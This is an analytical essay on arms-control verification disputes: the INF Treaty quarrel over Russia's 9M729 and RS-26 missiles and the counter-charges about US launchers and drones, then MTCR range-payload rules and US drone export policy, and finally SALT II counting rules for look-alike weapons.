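The 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, is a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The United States knew by 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile at the Kapustin Yar range, but did not immediately suspect a violation. Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that Russia could lawfully have been developing a missile for ships or aircraft, and that American officials learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

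A year later, Daniel Coats finally explained the charge in a briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, which the treaty would have allowed for a naval missile, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could be fired from a truck and had a proven range of well over 500 kilometres.

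The charge therefore depended on both sets of tests using the same missile. If they did, the long flights showed that its range was illegal, and the exception for naval missiles did not apply because Russia meant to use the missile on land. If Russia had tested two different missiles, both sets of tests could have been lawful.

Russia denied that the 9M729 missile existed until Washington published its name, and then denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an upgraded Iskander missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres when tested to its maximum range on 18 September 2017. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, but a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Because the 9M729 was a cruise missile, the short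 test was evidence of compliance but not proof. American officials had suggested that Russia kept its tests short by not filling the tank. Ryabkov answered that the design of the fuel system made this impossible.

### The display of January 2019

In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Russia had to get rid of the missile or its launcher, or verifiably reduce the missile's range (The Moscow Times, *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty*, 2018). Two weeks later, Moscow refused to allow an American inspection (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018).

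By mid-January Russia had softened its position, and at talks in Geneva it offered to show the missile to American experts if the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Thompson called the offer "a static display" and rejected it because it would not show the missile's range, according to Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty*. Press accounts describe a slightly better offer, in which Russia would also have demonstrated that the missile could not fly to a banned range. By then Washington was insisting that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers.

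Russia held its own display on 23 January for journalists and foreign military attachés, but no Americans came. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, commander of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728 and needed a new launcher, which held four missiles instead of two, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, gives further details in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019). The audience saw the missile's container but not the missile itself. Russian officials said the extra length held a larger warhead and different guidance equipment, and a cutaway diagram showed nearly the same engine and fuel tank as in the 9M728. The officials put the new missile's range at 480 kilometres, ten less than the old one's.

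A container shows roughly how long a missile is, but range also depends on the fuel, engine, weight and flight profile. Inspectors would have struggled to confirm the Russian figure of 480 kilometres even with the missile in the open, because it is only 4 percent below the limit. But *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) gives the American estimate as 2,500 kilometres, more than five times the Russian figure. Because the two figures are so far apart, inspectors who could open the missile and measure its tank and engine could probably have determined which was nearer the truth.

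They would still have had to establish that it was the right missile, because Russia could have shown a genuine short-range missile and kept the offending one elsewhere. American intelligence officials made a similar accusation in February 2019, telling the journalist Ankit Panda that the container and launcher on display had nothing to do with the missile that broke the treaty. They said the real one was larger, used a separate launcher and was a road-mobile version of the Kalibr, a Russian naval cruise missile.

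### Doubts about the American account

The February statement also raised problems. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, had said the missile was hard to find because its launcher closely resembled the Iskander's. But a Kalibr is about eight metres long and the 9M728 about six, so a launcher for a Kalibr-sized missile should be easier to recognise, and nobody outside government had reported seeing one. One possible explanation was that Russia had tested a naval missile from the fixed launcher and an unrelated short-range missile from the truck, and that American analysts had mistaken them for the same missile. That would mean American intelligence agencies had made a serious error in a judgment they held with high confidence.

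Washington's secrecy made the possibility hard to rule out. Matveyevsky had said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 flew less than the treaty limit. Podvig pointed out that this directly contradicted Coats, unless the Russian statement excluded naval missiles, which did not appear in the table shown at the briefing. He wanted American officials to say publicly which part of the statement was false, but did not expect them to.

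Critics also complained that the United States kept changing its account of which missile broke the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) wrote that Washington first named the R-500, then a Kalibr and only then the 9M729. This is partly unfair, because it was mainly outside experts who suspected the R-500 (also called the 9M728), and the Obama administration said it was the wrong missile. Kristensen's *NASIC Removes Russian INF-Violating Missile From Report* gives better evidence of confusion. It describes how a US Air Force intelligence centre listed a ground-launched Kalibr in a June 2017 report, then quietly published a corrected version without it.

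American officials also changed their description of the tests. In 2015 they said a missile had been "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges, but Coats said it flew that far only from a fixed launcher. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this less straightforward violation might partly explain why the Obama administration had not released "smoking gun" evidence. American analysts may also have disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted in 2014 that published range estimates differed wildly, which might help explain why the finding took six years.

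Some allies had more evidence. The Dutch government said it had independently confirmed the violation, and German intelligence called the American evidence convincing. In a 2025 technical analysis in The Insider, Fabian Hoffmann accepted that outsiders could not check the American test data, but concluded from the missile's characteristics that its range was well over the limit. The evidence favoured the American charge even before Russia used the missile in war, though until late 2018 the public had little means of judging that charge.

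### The RS-26 at the upper limit

A ballistic missile that had flown farther than 5,500 kilometres counted as an ICBM, however short its other flights were, so the INF Treaty did not cover it. Russia's RS-26, or Rubezh, fell outside the treaty for this reason. The Congressional Research Service lists four flights of the missile.

| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 (failed) | Plesetsk to Kura | About 5,800 km intended | One warhead |
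| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | About 5,800 km | One warhead |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | One warhead |
| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | "New combat payload", possibly several warheads |

One successful flight, about 5 percent over the 5,500-kilometre limit, put the missile outside the INF Treaty. American officials had known since 1988 that this could happen. When senators asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the banned SS-20, fly it past that limit and then test it at shorter distances, the chief INF negotiator, Maynard Glitman, said one long flight would make it a strategic missile.

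The State Department later narrowed this answer in a letter to the Senate. The missile could count as a new type covered by the treaty if it flew its shorter tests in a different configuration from its long test, for example with more warheads. The June 2013 flight might have been a problem under that reading. The October 2012 flight apparently was not, because the missile carried a single warhead, as it had on the long flight. The State Department did not say in the letter whether Moscow agreed with this reading, and the treaty's range test does not mention payload.

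An ICBM can hit nearer targets if its crew sends it on a higher or flatter path, or if it carries a heavier payload. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told senators in 1988 that nothing in the treaty stopped either side from aiming strategic missiles at targets the banned ones had covered. The RS-26 drew more suspicion because its demonstrated range was so close to the limit. A missile that flies only 5,800 kilometres can reach little of the United States from Russia, but it can reach all of Europe. The RS-26's design added to the suspicion. It was reportedly a Yars ICBM with one stage fewer, and Soviet engineers had made the SS-20 by shortening an earlier ICBM, the SS-16.

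The short flights also had an innocent explanation. Russia tests missile defence radars at Sary-Shagan, and it had fired older SS-25s along the same route to study how to get past defences. FAS compared the flights to an American test in which a Trident II, with a range of well over 7,400 kilometres, flew only 2,200. The comparison shows that short tests of long-range missiles are normal, but the Trident is launched from submarines, so the INF Treaty would not have covered it at any range.

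Brookings' *Allegations of Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Violations* found no basis for the claim of a violation that circulated in Congress in 2013. The US government never accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the RS-26. That position was legally correct, although critics could reasonably call the missile a circumvention. Calling it an ICBM also had a drawback for Russia, because each deployed missile would have counted toward the New START limits until that treaty expired.

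### Russia's counter-charges

Russia answered the 2014 accusation with three of its own, about American target missiles, armed drones and missile defence launchers. The first two accusations were already more than a decade old. None of the three was relevant to the range of the 9M729, but some Americans also doubted their own country's compliance. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, wrote that the United States was on the verge of violating the treaty if it had not already done so.

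Russia's case on target missiles was the weakest. The United States tests its missile defences by firing rockets that imitate an attack. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II ICBMs and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia's foreign ministry complained that such targets had similar characteristics to banned missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Exchange Monitor reported that Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, dismissed the complaint as "chaff".

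Article VII of the treaty allows booster rockets that would otherwise count as banned missiles if their stages are of existing types and do not come from the missiles listed in Article III. They may be used only in research, to test objects other than the boosters. Each side may have at most 35 launchers for them, fixed above ground at declared sites. In a fact sheet reproduced in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), the State Department says the United States met all these conditions. The Minuteman II was not a listed missile, and the tests were of the defences, not the rockets. Russia also alleged that some targets contained guidance parts from Pershing missiles, but the treaty let each side keep and reuse guidance equipment from missiles it destroyed.

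The complaint about drones had more support in the treaty's text. An armed Reaper drone appears to meet the definition of a cruise missile, because it is unmanned, self-propelled and flies on aerodynamic lift. The ban applies only to vehicles that deliver weapons, which the Reaper does. The United States replied that "missile" means a one-way system, whereas a drone returns and can fly again, but the definition does not include this condition. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that a drone with a pilot on the ground may not be "unmanned", but the word ordinarily means that nobody is aboard.

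Other parts of the treaty support the American reading. The range test measures a flight "from the point of launch to the point of impact", after the fuel has run out, which describes a missile and not an aircraft that lands. The treaty also defines a cruise missile launcher as a fixed launcher or a vehicle that transports, raises and fires the missile, while a Reaper takes off from a runway. So the United States probably had the better case, but it depended on context. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, went too far in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) by arguing that Moscow had not shown the drones to be weapon-delivery vehicles, since the United States openly used them to fire weapons. The negotiators could have prevented the argument by adding "one-way" to the definition. (Missile export controls group drones and cruise missiles together.)

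The dispute over the Mk-41 was the most serious of the three. The Mk-41 is a set of vertical launch tubes on American warships, and it can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a land-based version at Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site in Romania that became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. Russia argued that a launcher able to fire Tomahawks from land was a banned cruise missile launcher.

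The United States replied that the site held only interceptors, which the treaty exempts. It also said the land version shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. It added that nobody had ever used the land version to test or launch a banned missile.

The exemption for interceptors covers the missiles but does not mention their launchers, so it could not settle the dispute. The stronger American argument relied on the type rule, under which a launcher counts once one of its type has been tested with a ground-launched cruise missile. Ships had fired many Tomahawks from Mk-41s, but those were sea-launched missiles, so the rule did not apply. The treaty therefore did not cover the launchers in Romania until someone fired a cruise missile from one of them, or from another launcher of the same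 type on land.

Russia still had reason to worry about how quickly that could change. Article III banned by name an American ground-launched missile that was a version of the Tomahawk. Missing software is invisible from outside, and the INF Treaty did not require the visible differences that other agreements had used to tell similar weapons apart. An exchange of visits might have reassured both sides, but in Geneva Russia tied any demonstration of the launchers to its offer on the 9M729, and Washington insisted that the missile be destroyed.

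### After the treaty

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the treaty on 2 February 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August. The Pentagon had already announced plans to test a ground-launched Tomahawk in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Watch, March 20, 2019* (2019). On 18 August it fired one from a Mk-41 on land, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The test was lawful by then, and American officials said the launcher differed from those in Romania. But the test showed that the Mk-41 could fire a cruise missile from the ground, and under the treaty's type rule it would have made every launcher of the type used a banned launcher.

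Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of the banned ranges as long as the United States did not deploy its own, and ended it on 4 August 2025. The Insider argued that the moratorium had never been credible, given the 9M729's range. When Russia announced the end of the moratorium, it complained about the Precision Strike Missile, which the US Army had flown past 499 kilometres in October 2021 from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher. Russia noted that under the INF rules this flight would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the ban. That follows from the type rule, though the United States was no longer bound by it.

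In November 2024 Russia fired a ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ukraine's air force identified it as an RS-26, but Vladimir Putin said it was a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. If the Oreshnik is derived from the RS-26, critics were right that the design suited a shorter-range role. The strike does not show either missile's maximum range, and it cannot change the RS-26's status under the INF Treaty, because that status depended on the 2012 flight.

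The evidence on the 9M729 is more direct. Ukraine said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile 23 times since August and had hit targets more than 1,200 kilometres away, two and a half times the range Russia declared in 2019. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Russia could have changed the missile after the treaty ended. But Russia had said that the missile used virtually the same engine and fuel tank as its predecessor, which had a range of 490 kilometres. If Ukraine identified the missile correctly, either Russia's 2019 account was false or its engineers later more than doubled the missile's range.

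## Trading payload for range: missile export controls

The INF Treaty restricted missiles by range alone, while the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement on missile exports, uses both range and payload. Its strictest category, Category I, covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so one design has many possible ranges, and the seller chooses which to advertise.

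### What Category I covers

*U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) traces the 300-kilometre range threshold to the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, and the 500-kilogram payload threshold to intelligence agencies' agreement that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much. Together, the thresholds served as a proxy for a missile that could deliver a new nuclear power's bomb.

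Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I systems, whatever the buyer's purpose, though they may approve one on "rare occasions". They may never export factories for making these systems. Category II contains less sensitive items, including complete systems that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload, and governments have much more freedom to export these. But governments should presume denial for any missile, however small, if they judge that the buyer means to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The guidelines are not binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

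The definitions in the MTCR annex make it hard for sellers to escape controls by how they label a product. An item is "capable of" a use if it is suitable for that use, even if nobody has configured it for that. Engineers must calculate range with full tanks, and for cruise missiles and other drones they must assume a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. A cruise missile's payload includes its warhead, the removable structures that hold the warhead, its fuzes and its decoys. The annex also instructs governments reviewing an export to "take account of the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'", but gives no formula for doing so.

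### An illustrative calculation

This example uses an invented single-stage missile with 2,600 kilograms of propellant, 600 kilograms of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. The speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of its launch mass to its mass once the propellant is gone. Gravity and air resistance reduce that speed by 750 metres per second. The range is roughly the remaining speed squared, divided by g (9.81 metres per second squared), the formula for an object thrown at 45 degrees over flat ground with no air.

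| | 800 kg payload | 500 kg payload |
|---|---|---|
| Mass at launch | 4,000 kg | 3,700 kg |
| Mass with propellant gone | 1,400 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Speed gained (2,300 × ln of the ratio) | 2,415 m/s | 2,790 m/s |
| Speed after losses | 1,665 m/s | 2,040 m/s |
| Range | About 280 km | About 420 km |

Removing 300 kilograms barely changes the mass at launch, but it cuts the mass at burnout by a fifth. The missile ends up about 23 percent faster, and because range depends on the square of speed, it flies about 50 percent farther.

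This missile is in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms well past 300 kilometres. A seller could still make it appear to fall outside the category by truthfully advertising that it carries 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. Any payload above about 750 kilograms would similarly give a range under 300 kilometres.

### China's M-11 and Pakistan

China designed the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, mainly for export. According to Wolfsthal, its reported range was 280 kilometres with a payload of 800 kilograms. China argued that this range was below the 300-kilometre threshold. American officials replied that the missile would fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. The dispute was about what the category meant, since both sides could accept the same performance figures and still disagree. The American reading clearly fits the annex's wording better.

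But China was not a member and had not helped to write the annex. In *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues*, Chen (1994) argued that Beijing saw the M-11 as a tactical weapon, and that the founders could have settled such differences in the 1980s if they had invited China. Wolfsthal doubted this, because the founders wanted to stop the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and he thought a definition loose enough to satisfy Beijing would have been worse. Chen also complained that the United States acted as judge, jury and policeman, and that other members had not followed it in imposing sanctions. Both points fairly described how the standard worked in practice, since it had no enforcement of its own.

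Chen also objected on factual grounds, citing an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that the M-11's range was only 120 to 150 kilometres. If that was the range with 800 kilograms aboard, the trade-off might not have mattered. If the losses in the invented example are raised until the missile flies only that far with 800 kilograms, its range with 500 kilograms is only about 220 to 260 kilometres. But the low estimate is hard to believe, because the Chinese side accepted a range of 280 kilometres in the argument that Wolfsthal describes.

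American sanctions law gave the argument economic consequences. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2005), a report for Congress, traces the sequence. Washington imposed sanctions in June 1991 over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan. In Beijing that November, Secretary of State James Baker obtained a verbal promise that China would follow the regime's guidelines, and he told reporters that Chinese officials said this would cover the M-11. China put the promise in writing in February 1992, and the sanctions ended in March. In August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, and imposed new sanctions.

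Negotiators tried to close the gap in October 1994, when China accepted the American reading of the trade-off and agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explained that a missile counted if it could generate enough energy to do this, regardless of its demonstrated or advertised range and payload.

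Secretary of State Warren Christopher described the test more broadly, saying it also covered missiles that could be modified to meet the threshold (Scherr, 1994, *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*). Modification could mean much more than fitting a lighter warhead. Many small rockets could reach 300 kilometres with a bigger motor or longer propellant tanks, so a test of this kind needs a limit on how much modification counts.

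Chinese officials never publicly acknowledged that the M-11 was covered, which privately worried American officials. Kan also describes uncertainty over what China had accepted. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said China would follow both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China had agreed only to the guidelines. The instruction about trading range for payload is in the annex, so a promise limited to the guidelines would have left China some room to accept the 300-kilometre threshold but reject the calculation that put the M-11 over it, at least until the 1994 agreement.

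The two governments also disagreed about what China had shipped. Complete missiles were in Category I, and shipping them carried heavier American sanctions than shipping components, which were in Category II. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified in 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, nine months after its written promise. The missiles reportedly stayed in crates at an air base. American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had them, but the State Department said sanctions required a "high standard of evidence" and that it had not yet made a finding. Critics in Congress accused the administration of stalling to avoid punishing China.

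On 21 November 2000, Washington determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I items, then waived the sanctions in return for another Chinese promise. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that Pakistani entities would still face sanctions, though these would have little economic effect because other measures were already in place. The Chinese statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), repeated the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures but left out the word "inherently".

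China could not take the M-11 out of Category I by advertising it with a heavy payload. But the definition did not require anyone to act on the classification, and American officials had commercial and diplomatic reasons to delay a finding.

### Missiles advertised just under the line

Members of the regime have also disagreed with each other. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow air-launched cruise missile. The United States objected that the missile belonged in Category I. Britain and France maintained that the sale was consistent with their commitments, and went ahead with it.

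The Storm Shadow's warhead weighs about 450 kilograms, and published figures usually give the Black Shaheen a range of 290 kilometres. Both numbers are below the Category I thresholds, but the annex's present definitions measure payload and range differently. Fuzes, decoys and removable supports could bring the payload up to 500 kilograms. The Storm Shadow flies low to avoid radar, which burns more fuel than flying high, so if 290 kilometres is a low-altitude figure, the range under the annex could be well over 300. Determining the correct category would take detailed design data. Even a Category I classification would not have ruled out the sale, because the two governments could have called it one of the "rare occasions".

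Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. If those figures are true maximums, the Iskander-E, unlike the M-11, stays below the threshold even after trading range for payload, because adding 20 kilograms would shorten its range. They may not be, since Russia's own Iskander flies considerably farther. Under the annex, a smaller motor in the export version would count as a limit on range, but a software limit probably would not, because the definition of range disregards operational restrictions.

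The BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, originally had an advertised range of 290 kilometres and a warhead of up to 300 kilograms. That warhead is far too light for Category I, but a range of 300 kilometres would have put the missile in Category II as a complete system. India joined the regime in June 2016 and tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres the following March. The speed of the change suggests that export rules, as well as engineering, influenced the original range figure.

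### Why drones fell into Category I

The annex puts drones, armed or not, in the same Category I entry as cruise missiles, and names target drones and reconnaissance drones as examples. A surveillance drone's cameras, radios and removable recovery parachute all count as payload. The annex measures range one way, so returning to base doesn't exempt a drone. Under the INF Treaty, the United States had argued that a Reaper drone is not a missile because it returns.

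They were grouped because a buyer might turn a large drone into a cruise missile or use its technology to build one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that experts have raised this concern for at least 25 years, but that RAND, a research organisation, played down the risk in 2014 and 2018. It is unclear whether any country has tried it.

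Manned aircraft are exempt, however much they carry. The United States has exported Category I drones to several members of the regime, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy. According to press and expert reports, China and the UAE, which are not members, have also exported them. A UAE official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that the UAE neither made nor exported such systems.

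### The 2020 speed limit

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat some drones below a maximum speed as Category II. The proposal included a method for determining speed, which the annex lacked, and a definition of "cruise missile", because cruise missiles would stay under the old rules. The United States revised the proposal in response to other members' comments, but in July 2020 it went ahead alone with a policy of treating selected Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. This removed the strong presumption of denial for their export.

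*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), by the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, presented the change as a responsible national way of applying that presumption. The Commerce Department later argued that the drones concerned were widely used for surveillance and commercial work unrelated to delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Speed reasonably separates these drones from most jet-powered cruise missiles, since a Reaper flies at less than 500 kilometres per hour. Faster vehicles are also generally more effective at delivering weapons.

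But a slow drone can carry 500 kilograms just as well as a fast one, so the new test did not address the danger behind the original limit. The way Washington adopted it also annoyed other governments. In Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, described "great and widespread opposition" among America's closest allies. The Biden administration kept the policy.

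### The 2025 reinterpretation

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. An official said the policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The Jerusalem Post reported that the policy also cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones.

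The comparison with fighters has some merit, since an F-16 can deliver a heavy bomb and the regime has never covered it. Wolfsthal complained in 1994 that the United States applied a double standard by selling advanced aircraft while criticising China's missile sales, but he wanted to restrict aircraft too. Supporters also point out that American restraint did not keep large drones off the market. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomed the change but recommended pairing it with updated nonproliferation standards and strong safeguards. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called the change modest and argued for loosening controls on missiles as well.

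The comparison is a weak reading of the annex, which expressly puts reconnaissance drones in Category I. The 2025 policy is easier to defend as a use of each government's discretion over licences, but a presumption of denial means little if a government stops applying it to a whole class of listed systems. The 2020 policy at least kept a number that outsiders could check, while under the 2025 policy they have to rely on Washington's judgment of each sale.

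Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could legitimise doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Some loosening for missiles has followed, though the drone policy may not have caused it. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* says American reforms since 2018 helped enable Tomahawk sales to Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, as well as drone exports to India. All four buyers belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, so these sales are weak evidence of wider proliferation.

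Van Diepen also criticised a change that the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025. It allowed exports to certain space launch programmes in countries outside the regime, while still barring exports to those countries' Category I military missile programmes. According to the Arms Control Association, he objected that the regime had always applied the same basic rules to both kinds of rocket because they are interchangeable, and that the West had opposed Iran's and North Korea's space launch programmes for this reason. A government that licenses a rocket for its stated purpose is relying on the buyer's intentions, and the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre line was meant to avoid that.

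## Look-alikes and counting rules

Under SALT II, each side could see only the outer shape of the other's silos and aircraft, using satellites, whereas a government reviewing a missile export can ask the seller for design data. But several of the treaty's limits depended on what an object contained or what it was for. A silo holding a missile with one warhead could look just like one holding a missile with six, and a tanker converted from a bomber still looked much like a bomber. The negotiators dealt with these look-alikes in the agreed statements and common understandings printed beneath the treaty's articles.

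### The type rule

The INF Treaty's type rules, under which one example determined the status of all the others, had precedents in SALT II's rules for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. That treaty counted a missile type as a multiple-warhead type if its owner had ever flight-tested it with two or more such warheads, even if the owner had also tested it with only one. If a launcher had held or fired one of these missiles, all launchers of the same type counted too, apart from those used for testing and training.

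If the Soviet Union had put a single warhead on an RS-18, a missile it had tested with six, the silo would still have counted toward the treaty's limit of 820 land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. American analysts would not have needed to know how many warheads the missile carried. Without this rule, Soviet officials could have claimed that any particular silo held a single-warhead version, and photographs could not have disproved the claim.

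But the rule worked only if both sides agreed which launchers were of the same type, and unlike the five percent rule for new missiles, it gave no measurements for deciding this. That was a problem in the Soviet missile areas at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where Moscow could have argued that the single-warhead silos were a separate type. The negotiators avoided the argument by classifying the silos there by location and counting them all. Each single-warhead missile in the two areas therefore used up a place under the limit that Moscow could have used for a more powerful one.

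The two sides agreed that silos for multiple-warhead missiles had to look different from other silos, but only if a side built, converted or significantly altered them after the treaty entered into force. Work already under way at signature was exempt. The rule could not have helped tell apart the existing silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

### Bison tankers and submarine hunters

SALT II also counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type (the category at issue in the Backfire dispute), including those that no longer carried bombs, unless the aircraft had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. Satellites had to be able to detect them, although the owner could help by taking cooperative measures. Removing the bomb bay and covering the opening might have qualified, but painting a stripe on the aircraft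 would not have, because it could still drop bombs.

The Soviet Union agreed to give its thirty-one Bison tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. If left unaltered, they would all have counted toward the overall ceiling of 2,400. The negotiators did not specify which changes would be enough, and they had never defined a heavy bomber's mission, so the two governments could still have disagreed about whether a modified tanker counted. SALT II never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

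The START I negotiators put such aircraft in a separate category, "former heavy bombers", which covered tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft. FAS's *Agreed Statements*, a text of the understandings attached to the treaty, places all the remaining Bisons in this category except three that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo.

SALT II declared the Tu-142, a Soviet submarine hunter built on the Tu-95 bomber, a different type of aircraft from the Tu-95. It exempted the Tu-142 from the requirement for visible differences showing that it could not serve as a bomber. The exemption covered only the aircraft's "current configuration" for hunting submarines. The Soviet Union could improve the Tu-142 in that role, but could not cite the exemption as a precedent for other aircraft.

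Negotiators based this exception largely on the aircraft's purpose, and American analysts would have had to notice if Soviet engineers refitted it as a bomber. But naming the aircraft settled its status at once. START I kept a similar exemption for all Tu-142s and extended it to 37 Tu-95RTs, a naval reconnaissance version of the Tu-95 bomber. Exemptions by name work for aircraft that both sides already know, but they don't establish how to classify later designs.

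### Markers that do not show incapacity

In other cases SALT II required only an "externally observable difference", which could be a marker unrelated to what the weapon could do. In the table, "long-range" cruise missiles are those that can fly more than 600 kilometres, the threshold Ford and Brezhnev set at Vladivostok.

| Item | Category it would otherwise fall into | Visible difference required |
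|---|---|---|
| Tanker of a heavy bomber type | Heavy bombers | One showing incapacity |
| Other aircraft of a type equipped for long-range cruise missiles | Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | One showing incapacity |
| B-52, B-1, Tu-95 or Myasishchev without long-range cruise missiles | Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | A marker |
| Shorter-range cruise missile | Long-range cruise missiles | A marker in its design |
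| Unarmed drone | Cruise missiles | A marker in its design |
| New silo for a single-warhead missile | Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | A marker in its design |

The easier test for existing heavy bombers makes sense because passing it exempted them from only one of the two ceilings. A B-52 with the marker showing that it carried no long-range cruise missiles stayed out of the lower ceiling of 1,320 but still counted toward the ceiling of 2,400. An aircraft outside the heavy bomber category might have escaped both ceilings, so the negotiators demanded evidence that it could not do a heavy bomber's job.

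That reasoning does not explain why drones and shorter-range cruise missiles needed only a marker to escape the limits altogether. A more likely explanation is that few visible features could have shown what a missile or drone was unable to do. A cruise missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which are inside, and a drone that can carry a camera can probably carry a warhead of the same weight.

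A marker shows how the owner has classified a weapon, but an observer still has to trust that the owner did so honestly. The negotiators therefore added a ban on conversion for drones.

### Unarmed drones

SALT II called unarmed drones "unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles". If either side had tested or deployed one as a weapon, every drone of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. Other drones were exempt as long as their external design distinguished them from cruise missiles.

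Moscow wanted more protection than this. In its February 1979 message to the Soviet leadership, the State Department rejected a limit on the number of drones as neither justified nor practical. It offered instead to ban converting drones into cruise missiles and cruise missiles into drones. The final text applied both bans to cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

The ban on turning drones into cruise missiles kept the marker useful. A secretly armed drone would still look like a drone, so observers would put it in the wrong group. The ban made this a clear violation, though satellites would have struggled to detect work done inside a factory. Turning cruise missiles into drones would also have been risky, because the drones would have looked like missiles and engineers might easily have turned them back.

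The two governments also stated that they had no plans to test or deploy on aircraft any unarmed drones with a range above 600 kilometres, other than target drones, and promised to give notice well in advance if this changed. The promise had some value because the limits on air-launched cruise missiles lasted as long as the treaty, and a large fleet of long-range drones on bombers would have been hard to tell from a missile force.

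### The cost of counting harmless weapons

All these rules count some harmless weapons so that harmful ones cannot pass as harmless. The owner must either give up places under a ceiling or pay to alter or destroy equipment. Under START I, this burden became large enough that both sides wanted easier rules.

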